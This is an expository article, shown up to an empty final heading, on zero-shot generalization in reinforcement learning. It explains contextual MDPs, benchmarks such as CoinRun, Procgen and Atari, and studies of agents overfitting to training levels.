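# Contextual MDPs and Benchmarks for Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning

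## Training and testing a reinforcement learning agent on different environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn reward. For a long time, researchers judged an agent by its score in the same game or simulator where it had trained. An agent that scores very well there can still fail on a new level of the same game, against a new background, or in a slightly heavier robot body than the one it trained in.

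Zero-shot generalization means performing well in environments that the agent did not train in, with no further training there. To study it, researchers need a family of related environments, some for training and others for testing. The contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a family. Researchers also need benchmarks, which are shared environments with agreed rules for training and scoring. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 55 environments that could serve as benchmarks, from grid mazes to driving simulators.

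### An agent in a platform game

CoinRun is a small platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed for this kind of test. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program builds each level from a numeric seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are about four billion seeds.

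The agent is the program that controls the character, and everything else is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which includes the character's position and speed and the locations of the obstacles. The agent picks an action, such as a jump. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. An episode is one run through a level.

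A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it assigns a probability to each possible action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights so that the return goes up. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set *γ* to 0.999, which gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the coin sooner. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level, so a coin reached at step 50 counts for about 95 percent of its full reward and one reached at step 500 for about 61 percent.

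A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

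The agent does not always see the full state. In CoinRun, it observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. A single image does not show the character's velocity, which the agent must know to act optimally. A problem in which observations hide part of the state is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the ordinary MDP as the simplified case in which the observation reveals everything. To let the policy infer velocity, the designer can give it several recent frames at once or a memory in the form of a recurrent network. For their main results, Cobbe and colleagues instead painted two small squares in the corner of each image to encode horizontal and vertical speed. Such a simple fix is harder to find when the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in, for instance how heavy its robot body is.

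A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its policy. A state one step from the coin has a high value, and a state in mid-air above a saw blade has a low one. Many training algorithms learn a value function alongside the policy and use it to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

The usual baseline algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and making several small updates from that experience, while limiting how much the policy can change in each round. With the setting that did best in their tests, there is no further benefit to raising the probability of a good action, or lowering that of a bad one, by more than 20 percent in a round.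 PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Cobbe and colleagues used it to train their CoinRun agents.

### Scoring an agent where it trained

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers report accuracy on examples kept out of training, such as pictures an image classifier hasn't seen. A large network can memorize its training examples, so its accuracy on them doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on new ones.

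According to Kirk and colleagues, much of reinforcement learning research used benchmarks, such as Atari video games and simulated robots, that test a policy in exactly the same environment it trained on. In the original PPO experiments, for example, Schulman and colleagues scored each run on seven simulated robot tasks by its average reward over the last 100 episodes of training. They also compared algorithms on 49 Atari games by the reward earned during training. This is a sensible way to find out which algorithm learns a given task best, but it doesn't test whether the agent learned to play in general or only in that particular setup.

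An agent has overfitted when its policy depends on details of the training environments that do not carry over to others. In an extreme case, the agent has memorized which buttons to press on each level. A researcher who scores the agent only on its training levels cannot tell whether it has overfitted, because the agent can reach the coin on those levels with either a memorized route or a general skill at jumping.

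As in supervised learning, generalization can be measured by holding some levels out of training. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 CoinRun levels for 256 million time steps, or roughly 2.6 million steps per level, and then tested them on levels they had never played. Over five repetitions, the agents succeeded on about 99 percent of attempts at the training levels and about 67 percent at the new ones. The generalization gap is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments, which here is about 33 percentage points. Both sets of levels came from the same generator, so harder test levels cannot explain a gap of that size. The gap needs to be read alongside the scores themselves, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero.

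The old habit of testing agents on their training environments also affected which methods people tried. Reinforcement learning researchers used regularization, a group of techniques against overfitting, less often than supervised learning researchers did. Cobbe and colleagues plausibly attribute this to regularization having no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

### What "zero-shot" allows and forbids

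"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice attempts in the test environments. Its score is the return it earns within a single episode there. A policy with memory can still adapt during that episode, using the early part to work out what kind of environment it is in. For example, a walking robot might detect in its first few steps that its legs push it less far than usual, and change its gait.

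*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the example of a robot cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In a zero-shot evaluation, the robot must cook dinner correctly on its first attempt, with no practice dinners in that kitchen. It can still open the cabinets and remember what is in them, because this happens within the episode.

That second arrangement is common in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The agent typically gets several episodes in the new task, and in some versions the first few don't count toward its score. Beck and colleagues note that agents explore differently when they have these unscored episodes, because a risk that goes wrong doesn't lower the final score. In zero-shot generalization, the agent gets only one episode and it is scored, so any time the robot spends looking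 into cabinets uses up part of the one evening on which it is judged.

Fine-tuning continues an agent's training in the test environment. Unlike CoinRun, an earlier benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed this. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents could train on the test levels for up to a million time steps before receiving their final score.

"Generalization" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which is coping with new states of a single environment. An agent trained on one CoinRun level may land on a spot in that level where it has never stood, and a good policy will still choose a suitable action. The coin and the obstacles are the same as in training. Kirk and colleagues set this meaning aside and study zero-shot problems, in which the agent faces a different level.

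The term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" causes confusion because it resembles "zero-shot generalization". It often refers to methods that first train without rewards and then, given a new goal, infer suitable behaviour from a dataset of states labelled with the new reward. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these methods are by design a poor fit for zero-shot generalization, in which the agent must succeed on its first attempt with no prior data about the task. Usage is not settled, though, and Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, applies the term to the whole problem of meeting a new task or domain without practice, including methods that need a small labelled dataset.

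Kirk and colleagues defend the strict zero-shot rule, though they grant that a deployed system could often collect some data on site. They do so partly because current algorithms need too much experience, and make too many dangerous mistakes along the way, to learn from scratch in the real world. Even a system that keeps learning after deployment has to behave tolerably on the first day. They add that in high-stakes settings someone may have to verify or audit the policy, and would have to repeat much of that work after every update. These are good reasons to measure zero-shot generalization, but *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls it impossible when there are only a few training environments and no prior knowledge of how the environments are related.

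### Four ways a test environment can differ

A test environment can differ from the training environments in its starting situations and layout (state shift), in what the agent sees (observation shift), in how the world responds to actions (dynamics shift), or in what earns reward (reward shift). Kirk and colleagues describe self-driving cars as a case where all four occur, and the driving examples below follow theirs.

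| Shift | What changes | In a platform game | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Starting situations and layouts | A new arrangement of platforms and obstacles | A new city |
| Observation | What the agent sees | The same level against a different background | Different weather or time of day |
| Dynamics | How the world responds to an action | A heavier character that jumps less high | A different road surface |
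| Reward | What earns reward | A gem counts and the coin no longer does | A different destination |

Dynamics shift and reward shift are easy to confuse, since both can require different behaviour in a scene that looks the same. Jeen distinguishes them using a thermostat. An agent that learned to hold a house at 22°C faces a reward shift if it must now hold the house at 18°C. It faces a dynamics shift if it must hold 22°C in an office building, where the target is the same but the physics differ. Under reward shift, the agent usually needs some indication of the new goal, because it couldn't tell from the look of the level that gems now count towards the reward.

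Several shifts often occur at once. Rain changes both a car's camera images and its tyres' grip, and 34 of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' list vary more than one thing. A lower score in such an environment does not by itself show whether the agent failed to recognize what it saw or failed to control what it recognized. Researchers are still working to separate these causes. *Before We Adapt* (2026), for instance, makes controlled changes to the physics and to the form of the observations to find out which factors limit the reuse of learned behaviour. It is therefore useful to check first which of the four shifts a benchmark tests.

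A higher test score can have more than one explanation. Suppose one CoinRun agent trains against ten backgrounds and another against a thousand, and the second does better on new levels. It may have learned that backgrounds don't matter, in which case it should cope with any background. Or it may have trained on so many that the test backgrounds resemble some it already knew, in which case it would fail on one unlike any of them. An agent of either kind could get the same score on an ordinary test set.

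## How agents memorized fixed environments

A simulator is deterministic if the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. The Atari 2600 games console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on its games, originally started every game in the same state. An agent that found a high-scoring sequence of button presses could therefore repeat the score by pressing the same buttons at the same moments, without using the screen.

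A training score can be misleading even when the agent isn't replaying memorized actions. The agent may react to what is on the screen in ways that work only on the few levels where it trained. It may also play the original game well but fail when the traffic speeds up or the targets become invisible. The usual remedy for replay is to add random noise to the game, but experiments between 2017 and 2020 showed that this does little to prevent either of these failures.

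### Replaying a recorded sequence

The Brute is a search program that exploits determinism. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe how it works. The program stores each episode as a path through a tree. A node in the tree is a history, meaning the full list of actions and screens so far, and each branch is a possible next action. After an episode, the program works backwards from the end and updates the value of each action on the path:

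*q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max *q*(*h*′, *b*)

Here *h* is the history, *a* the action, *r* the reward that followed, and *h*′ the longer history that resulted. The maximum is over the next actions *b*. One attempt at an action is enough to learn its reward and its result, because the game always responds the same way. In the next episode, the Brute follows the best path it has found, with an occasional random action in case there is a better one. It deviates less often at nodes it has visited many times, so it mostly extends a few promising paths.

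The histories include screens, but in a deterministic game the actions already determine the screens. The Brute doesn't recognize similarities between images, so if it reaches two nearly identical positions by different routes, it treats them as unrelated and has to learn each from scratch.

Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Their own comparison used a different protocol on five games, and the results were more mixed. One of the methods they compared with the Brute was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action based on recent screens. Each program played 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 episodes.

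| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored lower than DQN on three of the five deterministic games. On the other two, Asterix and Space Invaders, it scored about twice as much as DQN, even though it could not distinguish between objects in the game, such as aliens and shields.

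The columns for sticky actions show what happened when Machado and colleagues added noise. With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

*A*ₜ = the agent's new action, with probability 1 − *ς*
*A*ₜ = the action executed just before, with probability *ς*

They set *ς* to 0.25. Delays are short, since the chance that an old action is still running after three frames is 0.25³, or under 2 percent. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for a late jump, but a recorded sequence can't, so its errors add up. If the recording changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. After a delay, the game's history is usually no longer in the Brute's tree. The Brute's score on Asterix fell by more than 95 percent, while DQN's fell by about 11 percent.

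Researchers had tried other kinds of noise, such as starting each test with a random number of idle steps or from a random point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones adds noise throughout the episode, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for instance, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid.

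Replay can still work in some games with sticky actions. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used a milder form of sticky actions in their benchmark of *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, where each action lasts four frames and has a 25 percent chance of starting one frame late. They also wrote a script called JERK that ignores the screen, tracks the average reward of each action sequence it has tried, and replays the best ones increasingly often. With a million time steps on each test level, JERK averaged 1,904 points, while PPO trained from scratch on the same levels averaged 1,489. Nichol and colleagues attributed this to JERK's perfect memory and an exploration strategy tailored to the game. The delay of a sixtieth of a second also probably matters less in Sonic, where an agent earns reward for moving further right, than in a game that needs exact timing.

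### Overfitting to a few levels

A neural network that reacts to the screen can still memorize levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured this in small grid mazes. Each maze contains two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode. A perfect run earns 2.1, and an agent that has not taken the key after 200 steps loses a point. A seed fixes the layout of each maze, and the agent sees the whole map.

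The team trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones from the same generator. They then repeated the experiment with random rewards. In this version, each object in a training maze had a 50 percent chance of having the sign of its reward flipped, and the flips stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. The type of an object no longer gave any clue to its value, so an agent could score well only by recognizing the maze and remembering which objects paid off there. The test mazes kept the normal rewards. These are the scores in the simplest mazes, which are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares:

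| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training score | Normal rewards: score on new mazes | Random rewards: training score | Random rewards: score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every group of agents had a perfect training score, whether or not it solved new mazes. With random rewards, the networks could memorize up to about 1,000 mazes. Yet agents with the same capacity, trained on 1,000 normal mazes, learned something that worked on new ones. The ability to memorize therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will generalize.

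The type of network also mattered. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every location and so tend to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Fully connected networks, which lack this built-in tendency, also scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 normal mazes but only 1.6 on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether noise would expose the overfitted agents by scoring agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, again at 25 percent. Agents that had trained on only 10 mazes kept their high scores, although they failed on new mazes. In one recorded path, a sticky action pushed such an agent off its route in a familiar maze, but it stepped back and went on to collect the full reward. This suggests that it had in effect also memorized what to do on the squares around its route, which Zhang and colleagues call a "soft" lookup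 table. Sticky actions only move an agent to nearby positions in the same maze, which such a table already covers.

Starting the same agent in a distant part of that maze did expose the memorization, because the agent achieved nothing in the whole episode. But random starts are not a reliable test either, since agents trained on many mazes with random rewards could find their way from anywhere and had still memorized where the rewards were. Adding sticky actions and random starts during training raised scores on new mazes slightly, but agents in the simplest mazes still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly.

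The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of training seeds from 1 to 100 in simulated control tasks and tested on 100 other seeds. Each seed sets the starting position and, for a robot arm, the target. About 10 seeds were enough for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box, the average test return was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100 (closer to zero is better). When the researchers put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one was the target, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 training seeds.

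They also ran their own random-reward test. They divided the possible states into three regions and gave each region a set probability of having its reward multiplied by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each seed. An agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, the agent learned the true reward instead, because in these simple tasks a modest number of seeds made memorizing harder than learning the task. But when they randomized every region, performance collapsed even with 100 seeds.

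Agents needed far more variety when the environments used natural images. When the agent had to uncover and identify a hidden handwritten digit, a gap between training and test performance remained with 10,000 training images. Separately from CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues tested agents on mazes in which they could see only a 9-by-9 patch around themselves, and found a sizeable gap after training on 20,000 mazes.

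By this standard, a commercial video game has very few levels. The Sonic benchmark has 58, and Nichol and colleagues set aside 11 of them for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts, so the main change is a state shift. They trained one PPO agent on all 47 training levels and then let it practise on each test level. It averaged 3,128 points, about twice as many as PPO without the earlier training, while human players averaged 7,438. After about 50 million time steps of joint training, further gains on the training levels no longer helped on the test levels. The agent's zero-shot score stopped improving after the first few million steps.

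### A fixed sequence of levels

Many video games present their levels in a fixed order, which limits the variety an agent sees in training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this effect in Procgen, a suite of 16 small games with procedurally generated levels. Procgen normally samples a new level for each episode, but in this experiment every episode followed the same sequence of levels, starting from the first. An agent advanced by completing a level, and any failure ended the episode. Agents train on Atari games in roughly the same way. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game, even on the easy setting.

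In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves seemed to show steady progress. Cobbe and colleagues then kept the games and difficulty the same but randomized the sequence of levels. The agents' scores collapsed, and the team concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

The fixed order makes the problem worse than a small training set alone would. An agent must complete levels 1 to 9 to see level 10, so most of its experience comes from the start of the sequence. It can also keep raising its score by memorizing one level after another. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents memorized button presses or reactions to particular images, because Procgen games are deterministic and either would work on a fixed sequence.

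### Failing on a changed game

The Atari 2600 console had switches that changed the gameplay of many games, for example by adding faster traffic or hiding the targets. Machado and colleagues added these modes to the Arcade Learning Environment, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used them to test generalization in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then evaluated it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of those modes for the same number of frames.

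| Changed mode | Agent from the default mode | Agent trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more vehicles, all faster, and buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until the ball hits one | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| H.E.R.O.: starts at level 5 instead of level 1 | 82 | 1,425 |

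In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road, and the strategy of moving up while avoiding cars works in every mode. DQN scored 31.4 on the default mode but about half that when the same cars varied their speed, so it evidently hadn't learned that general strategy.

Farebrother and colleagues used sticky actions, but their agents still failed. Sticky actions change the timing of the chicken's steps but not how the cars move, so the agents never encountered a car that slows down in training and could not learn how to respond to one.

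Only some of these failures are overfitting. In the Freeway modes with more and faster traffic, the default agent's score rose early in training and then fell as it kept training on the default mode, which is typical of overfitting. The other games showed no clear peak. An agent trained on Breakout with visible bricks has no reason to learn to play without seeing them, however well it learns the original game. Regularization raised the score on fast Freeway from 0.2 to 5.8 but lowered the score on Breakout with hidden bricks from 43 to 31.

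An agent can also have useful knowledge that its zero-shot score doesn't reflect. After another 50 million frames of training on fast Freeway, the regularized agent reached 25.4, against 4.8 for an agent that started from scratch. Part of that advantage may be that a chicken that already tends to walk upwards will find the reward sooner.

### Evaluation on separate levels

Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark through their own choices. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned that an agent can fit the environments used to evaluate it and get a misleadingly high score. They proposed scoring agents on several environments drawn from a distribution. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers noted that many published results came from very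 few environments, and that the algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit them. Such settings may work less well in other environments, even if each agent learns from scratch. Machado and colleagues recommended tuning on a few Atari games and reporting results on the rest, a rule that earlier work had followed inconsistently.

Sticky actions are now the default in the standard Atari software, with the repeat probability still at 25 percent. Researchers continue to train and score agents on the same Atari game to compare how well or how fast algorithms learn it. For claims about generalization, they test agents on levels or settings kept out of training, which Zhang and colleagues recommended even for noisy environments. Procgen's standard protocol, for example, is to train on 500 levels of a game, or 200 on the easy setting, and to test on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce.

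## The contextual MDP: a family of environments indexed by a context

A contextual MDP (CMDP) is a family of decision problems with a probability distribution over its members. Each member is labeled by its context, which can be a seed, a name such as "night driving", or a list of numbers such as friction and mass. A CMDP can therefore describe both Procgen's protocol, which divides levels by seed, and a robot benchmark that might divide simulated floors by friction.

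### The parts of the definition

In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, a CMDP consists of:

- a set *C* of contexts, with a probability distribution *p*(*c*) over them
- a set of underlying states *s*, such as a character's position and speed, with a distribution *p*(*s* | *c*) over starting states for each context
- a set of actions *a*, which is the same in every context
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state
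- an observation function *φ*(*s*, *c*), which determines what the agent sees
- a reward function *R*

At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context from *p*(*c*) and then a starting state from *p*(*s* | *c*). The full state is the pair (*s*, *c*), and both *T* and *R* depend on it. As the agent acts, *s* can change but *c* cannot:

*T*((*s*′, *c*′) | (*s*, *c*), *a*) = 0 whenever *c*′ ≠ *c*

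If night falls halfway through an episode, for example, the current light level is part of *s*, but the context could still fix when night falls.

The context can change the starting states (state shift), the observation function (observation shift), the transition function (dynamics shift) and the reward function (reward shift). Fixing the context leaves one ordinary environment, such as a CoinRun level.

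### Training contexts, test contexts and the objective

To set up an experiment, a researcher chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts from *C*. Each set defines a smaller CMDP with the same states, actions and functions. Only the distribution over contexts changes:

*p*′(*c*) = *p*(*c*) / *Z* if *c* is in the chosen set, and 0 otherwise

Here *Z* is the total probability of the chosen contexts, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

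Kirk and colleagues call the resulting task a zero-shot policy transfer problem. The aim is to find the policy *π* with the highest value of

*J*(*π*) = the expected return of *π* in context *c*, averaged over the test contexts

The policy can use everything it has observed so far in the episode. The learning algorithm must produce the policy from the training contexts alone, within a fixed number of time steps and episodes. On Procgen's easy setting, the algorithm gets 25 million time steps on 200 levels, with no limit on episodes. In one variant, the algorithm may choose how often to train in each context, for instance to repeat hard levels, but it can't use contexts outside the training set.

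### A corridor with four contexts

A robot starts at square 0 of a corridor with a charging pad at square 2. It has two actions, a short push and a long push. Stopping on the pad earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the robot slides past the pad, it falls off the end of the corridor and the episode ends with no reward. The walls are grey or red, and the floor is rough or slippery. The slippery floor has half the friction, so the robot slides twice as far. The four combinations are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9.

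| Context | Short push moves | Long push moves | Return from short pushes | Return from a long push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey walls, rough floor | 1 square | 2 squares | 0.9 | 1 |
| Grey walls, slippery floor | 2 squares | 4 squares | 1 | 0 |
| Red walls, rough floor | 1 square | 2 squares | 0.9 | 1 |
| Red walls, slippery floor | 2 squares | 4 squares | 1 | 0 |

Colour changes only the observation function, and friction changes only the transition function. The starting square and the reward function are the same in all four contexts. The robot's camera shows its square and the wall colour but not the friction. On a rough floor, the robot needs two short pushes to reach the pad, so the reward arrives one step later and counts for 0.9.

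Suppose the training contexts are grey-rough and red-slippery, each with probability 1/2. Wall colour predicts friction in these contexts, so the robot can learn to use a long push between grey walls and a short push between red ones. This rule earns a return of 1 in both. The test contexts are grey-slippery and red-rough. In the first, the robot makes a long push, falls off the end and earns 0. In the second, it needs two short pushes and earns 0.9. Its average test return is 0.45, so its generalization gap is 0.55. A robot that always used short pushes would average 0.95 in both training and testing, but training favours the colour rule because it earns more in the training contexts.

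Now suppose the robot trains in both grey contexts and is tested in the two red ones. Colour is constant in training, so the robot can no longer use it to infer the friction. Its best strategy is to use short pushes, which average 0.95, while starting with a long push averages 0.5. But nothing in training determines what the robot will do between red walls. If its network responds to red walls as it does to grey ones, the robot averages 0.95 in the test. If the network happens to respond to red with long pushes, the robot averages 0.5, even though its training score is the same.

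### Context as a label or as part of the state

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined the CMDP as a function that maps each context to an MDP. All the MDPs have the same states and actions. One of their examples is a website that must infer a visitor's age or gender from the pages the visitor opens.

They argued against making the context part of the state. Because the context never changes, no action leads from a state in one context to a state in another, so the combined problem splits into unconnected pieces. The corridor robot has four underlying states: squares 0, 1 and 2, and off the end. With four contexts there are 16 combined states, so a transition table for one action has 256 entries, of which 192 are always zero. Four separate 16-entry tables, one per context, would together hold the same information.

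Hallak and colleagues also studied a different problem. Their learner repeatedly encounters a small, known number of contexts and tries to collect as much reward as possible over all episodes while it learns, with no separate test.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, instead made the context a fixed part of the state, and Kirk and colleagues adopted this version. It turns the whole family into a single decision problem, which is a POMDP if the agent can't see the context, so existing theory about hidden states applies. Ghosh and colleagues train an agent on a sample of contexts and score it on the full set, including the training contexts, whereas Kirk and colleagues allow any test set. If Hallak's version includes a distribution over contexts, the two versions can describe the same environments. Researchers still use both. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned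 Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) gives each context its own transition and reward functions.

If we treat the family as one problem, we can also ask whether an agent could have reached a test situation during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study a grid of four rooms in which the agent sees everything, so it can identify its task from the starting state. If a test task differs from a training task only in the agent's starting position, the agent could have walked to that position in training. A policy that is optimal from every state reachable in training is therefore also optimal in the test task. If the doorways have moved, no sequence of actions in training leads to the test situation, and this argument no longer applies.

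Researchers must also decide whether a random seed counts as a context or as noise. Suppose each push in the corridor has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the simulator uses a seed to decide which pushes fail. If the seed is a context, each seed gives a separate deterministic environment, and an agent that trains on a few seeds could memorize which pushes fail. If the seed is noise, there is one environment with unreliable pushes, and the failures vary between episodes. Kirk and colleagues treat this kind of randomness as noise, because nobody controls it in the real world. In Procgen, however, the seed that builds a level is the context.

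### Related families of environments

A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs whose dynamics depend on a parameter the agent cannot observe. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that must swing bats of different weights and lengths. The parameter stays constant during a task, and the reward function is the same for every bat. Later versions let the parameter affect the reward too. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also lets it change during an episode, whereas a context stays fixed within an episode.

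A block MDP is a single environment with a few underlying states and possibly infinitely many observations, such as images. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each observation comes from only one state. An agent can then learn to decode images into states, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend directly on how many images are possible. In the corridor, every image shows which square the robot is on, whatever the wall colour, but no single image shows the friction. Confusingly, Du and colleagues use the word "context" for the observation at each step.

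In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) build a family of environments from one MDP by varying only what the agent sees. Each observation combines features shared by the whole family, such as monsters and items, with features that vary, such as background textures. A policy that ignores the varying features gets the same return in every environment. They had found that agents in the *Sonic* benchmark relied on the on-screen timer, which advances as the character does. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training score, and covering the scoreboard during training raised test scores by about 10 percent.

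| Family | What differs between members | Relation to the CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Dynamics, and in later versions reward | A CMDP whose context the agent can't see |
| Block MDP | Nothing, as it is a single environment | An extra assumption that a CMDP can include |
| Song and colleagues' family | Observations | A CMDP with observation shift only |

### Why the definition gives no guarantee

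The definition of a CMDP doesn't require contexts to resemble one another. In a fifth corridor, a push could move the robot backwards, and the robot couldn't learn this from any amount of training in the other four. Kirk and colleagues conclude that proving anything about performance in new contexts is almost certainly impossible without further assumptions.

Researchers often assume that the training contexts are drawn at random from the same distribution as the test contexts. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) models prostate cancer treatment as a CMDP and proves a guarantee under this assumption. With finitely many states, observations and actions, the policy that does best on enough sampled contexts also does well on new ones from that distribution. The result is useful only if the distribution includes the contexts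 of interest and an algorithm can find that best policy.

Finding a good policy can take an impractical amount of experience even when the environments are very similar, as Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved. They consider environments with the same states and actions, episodes of *H* steps, and returns between 0 and 1. If rewards differ between environments by at most *ξ*ᵣ at each step, and transition probabilities by at most *ξ*ₜ, then a policy's expected return differs between any two of them by at most

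*H*(*ξ*ᵣ + *ξ*ₜ)

Suppose the transitions are identical and *H* is 100. If rewards differ by at most 0.0001, returns differ by at most 0.01, so a good policy for one environment is good for all of them. If rewards differ by up to 0.01, or 1/*H*, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible returns.

Malik and colleagues show that the problem can become extremely hard at about this point, under conditions that otherwise favour the learner. The environments have the same deterministic transitions, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Each environment is easy to solve by itself. The learner can sample environments for free and test any action in any state without having to travel there. Yet there are families in which any algorithm needs a number of queries on the order of

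min(|*A*|ᴴ, 2ᵈ)

to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best policy of a simple linear kind. Here |*A*| is the number of actions and *d* is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries. In the proof, every sequence of actions is a separate path through a branching tree, and the small reward differences are enough to hide the one path that works everywhere.

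Malik and colleagues also prove a positive result under a stronger condition, in which one policy is nearly optimal from every state in every environment. If the environments also have the same deterministic transitions, an algorithm can build a good policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples some environments, estimates the best return still possible after each action, and picks the action with the highest average. This works because the shared policy can earn close to those returns in all the environments. Without such a policy, each environment might need different actions later, and the average could be higher than any single policy can achieve. They call this a toy setting. Their hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a benchmark such as CoinRun is this hard.

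### What smoothness adds

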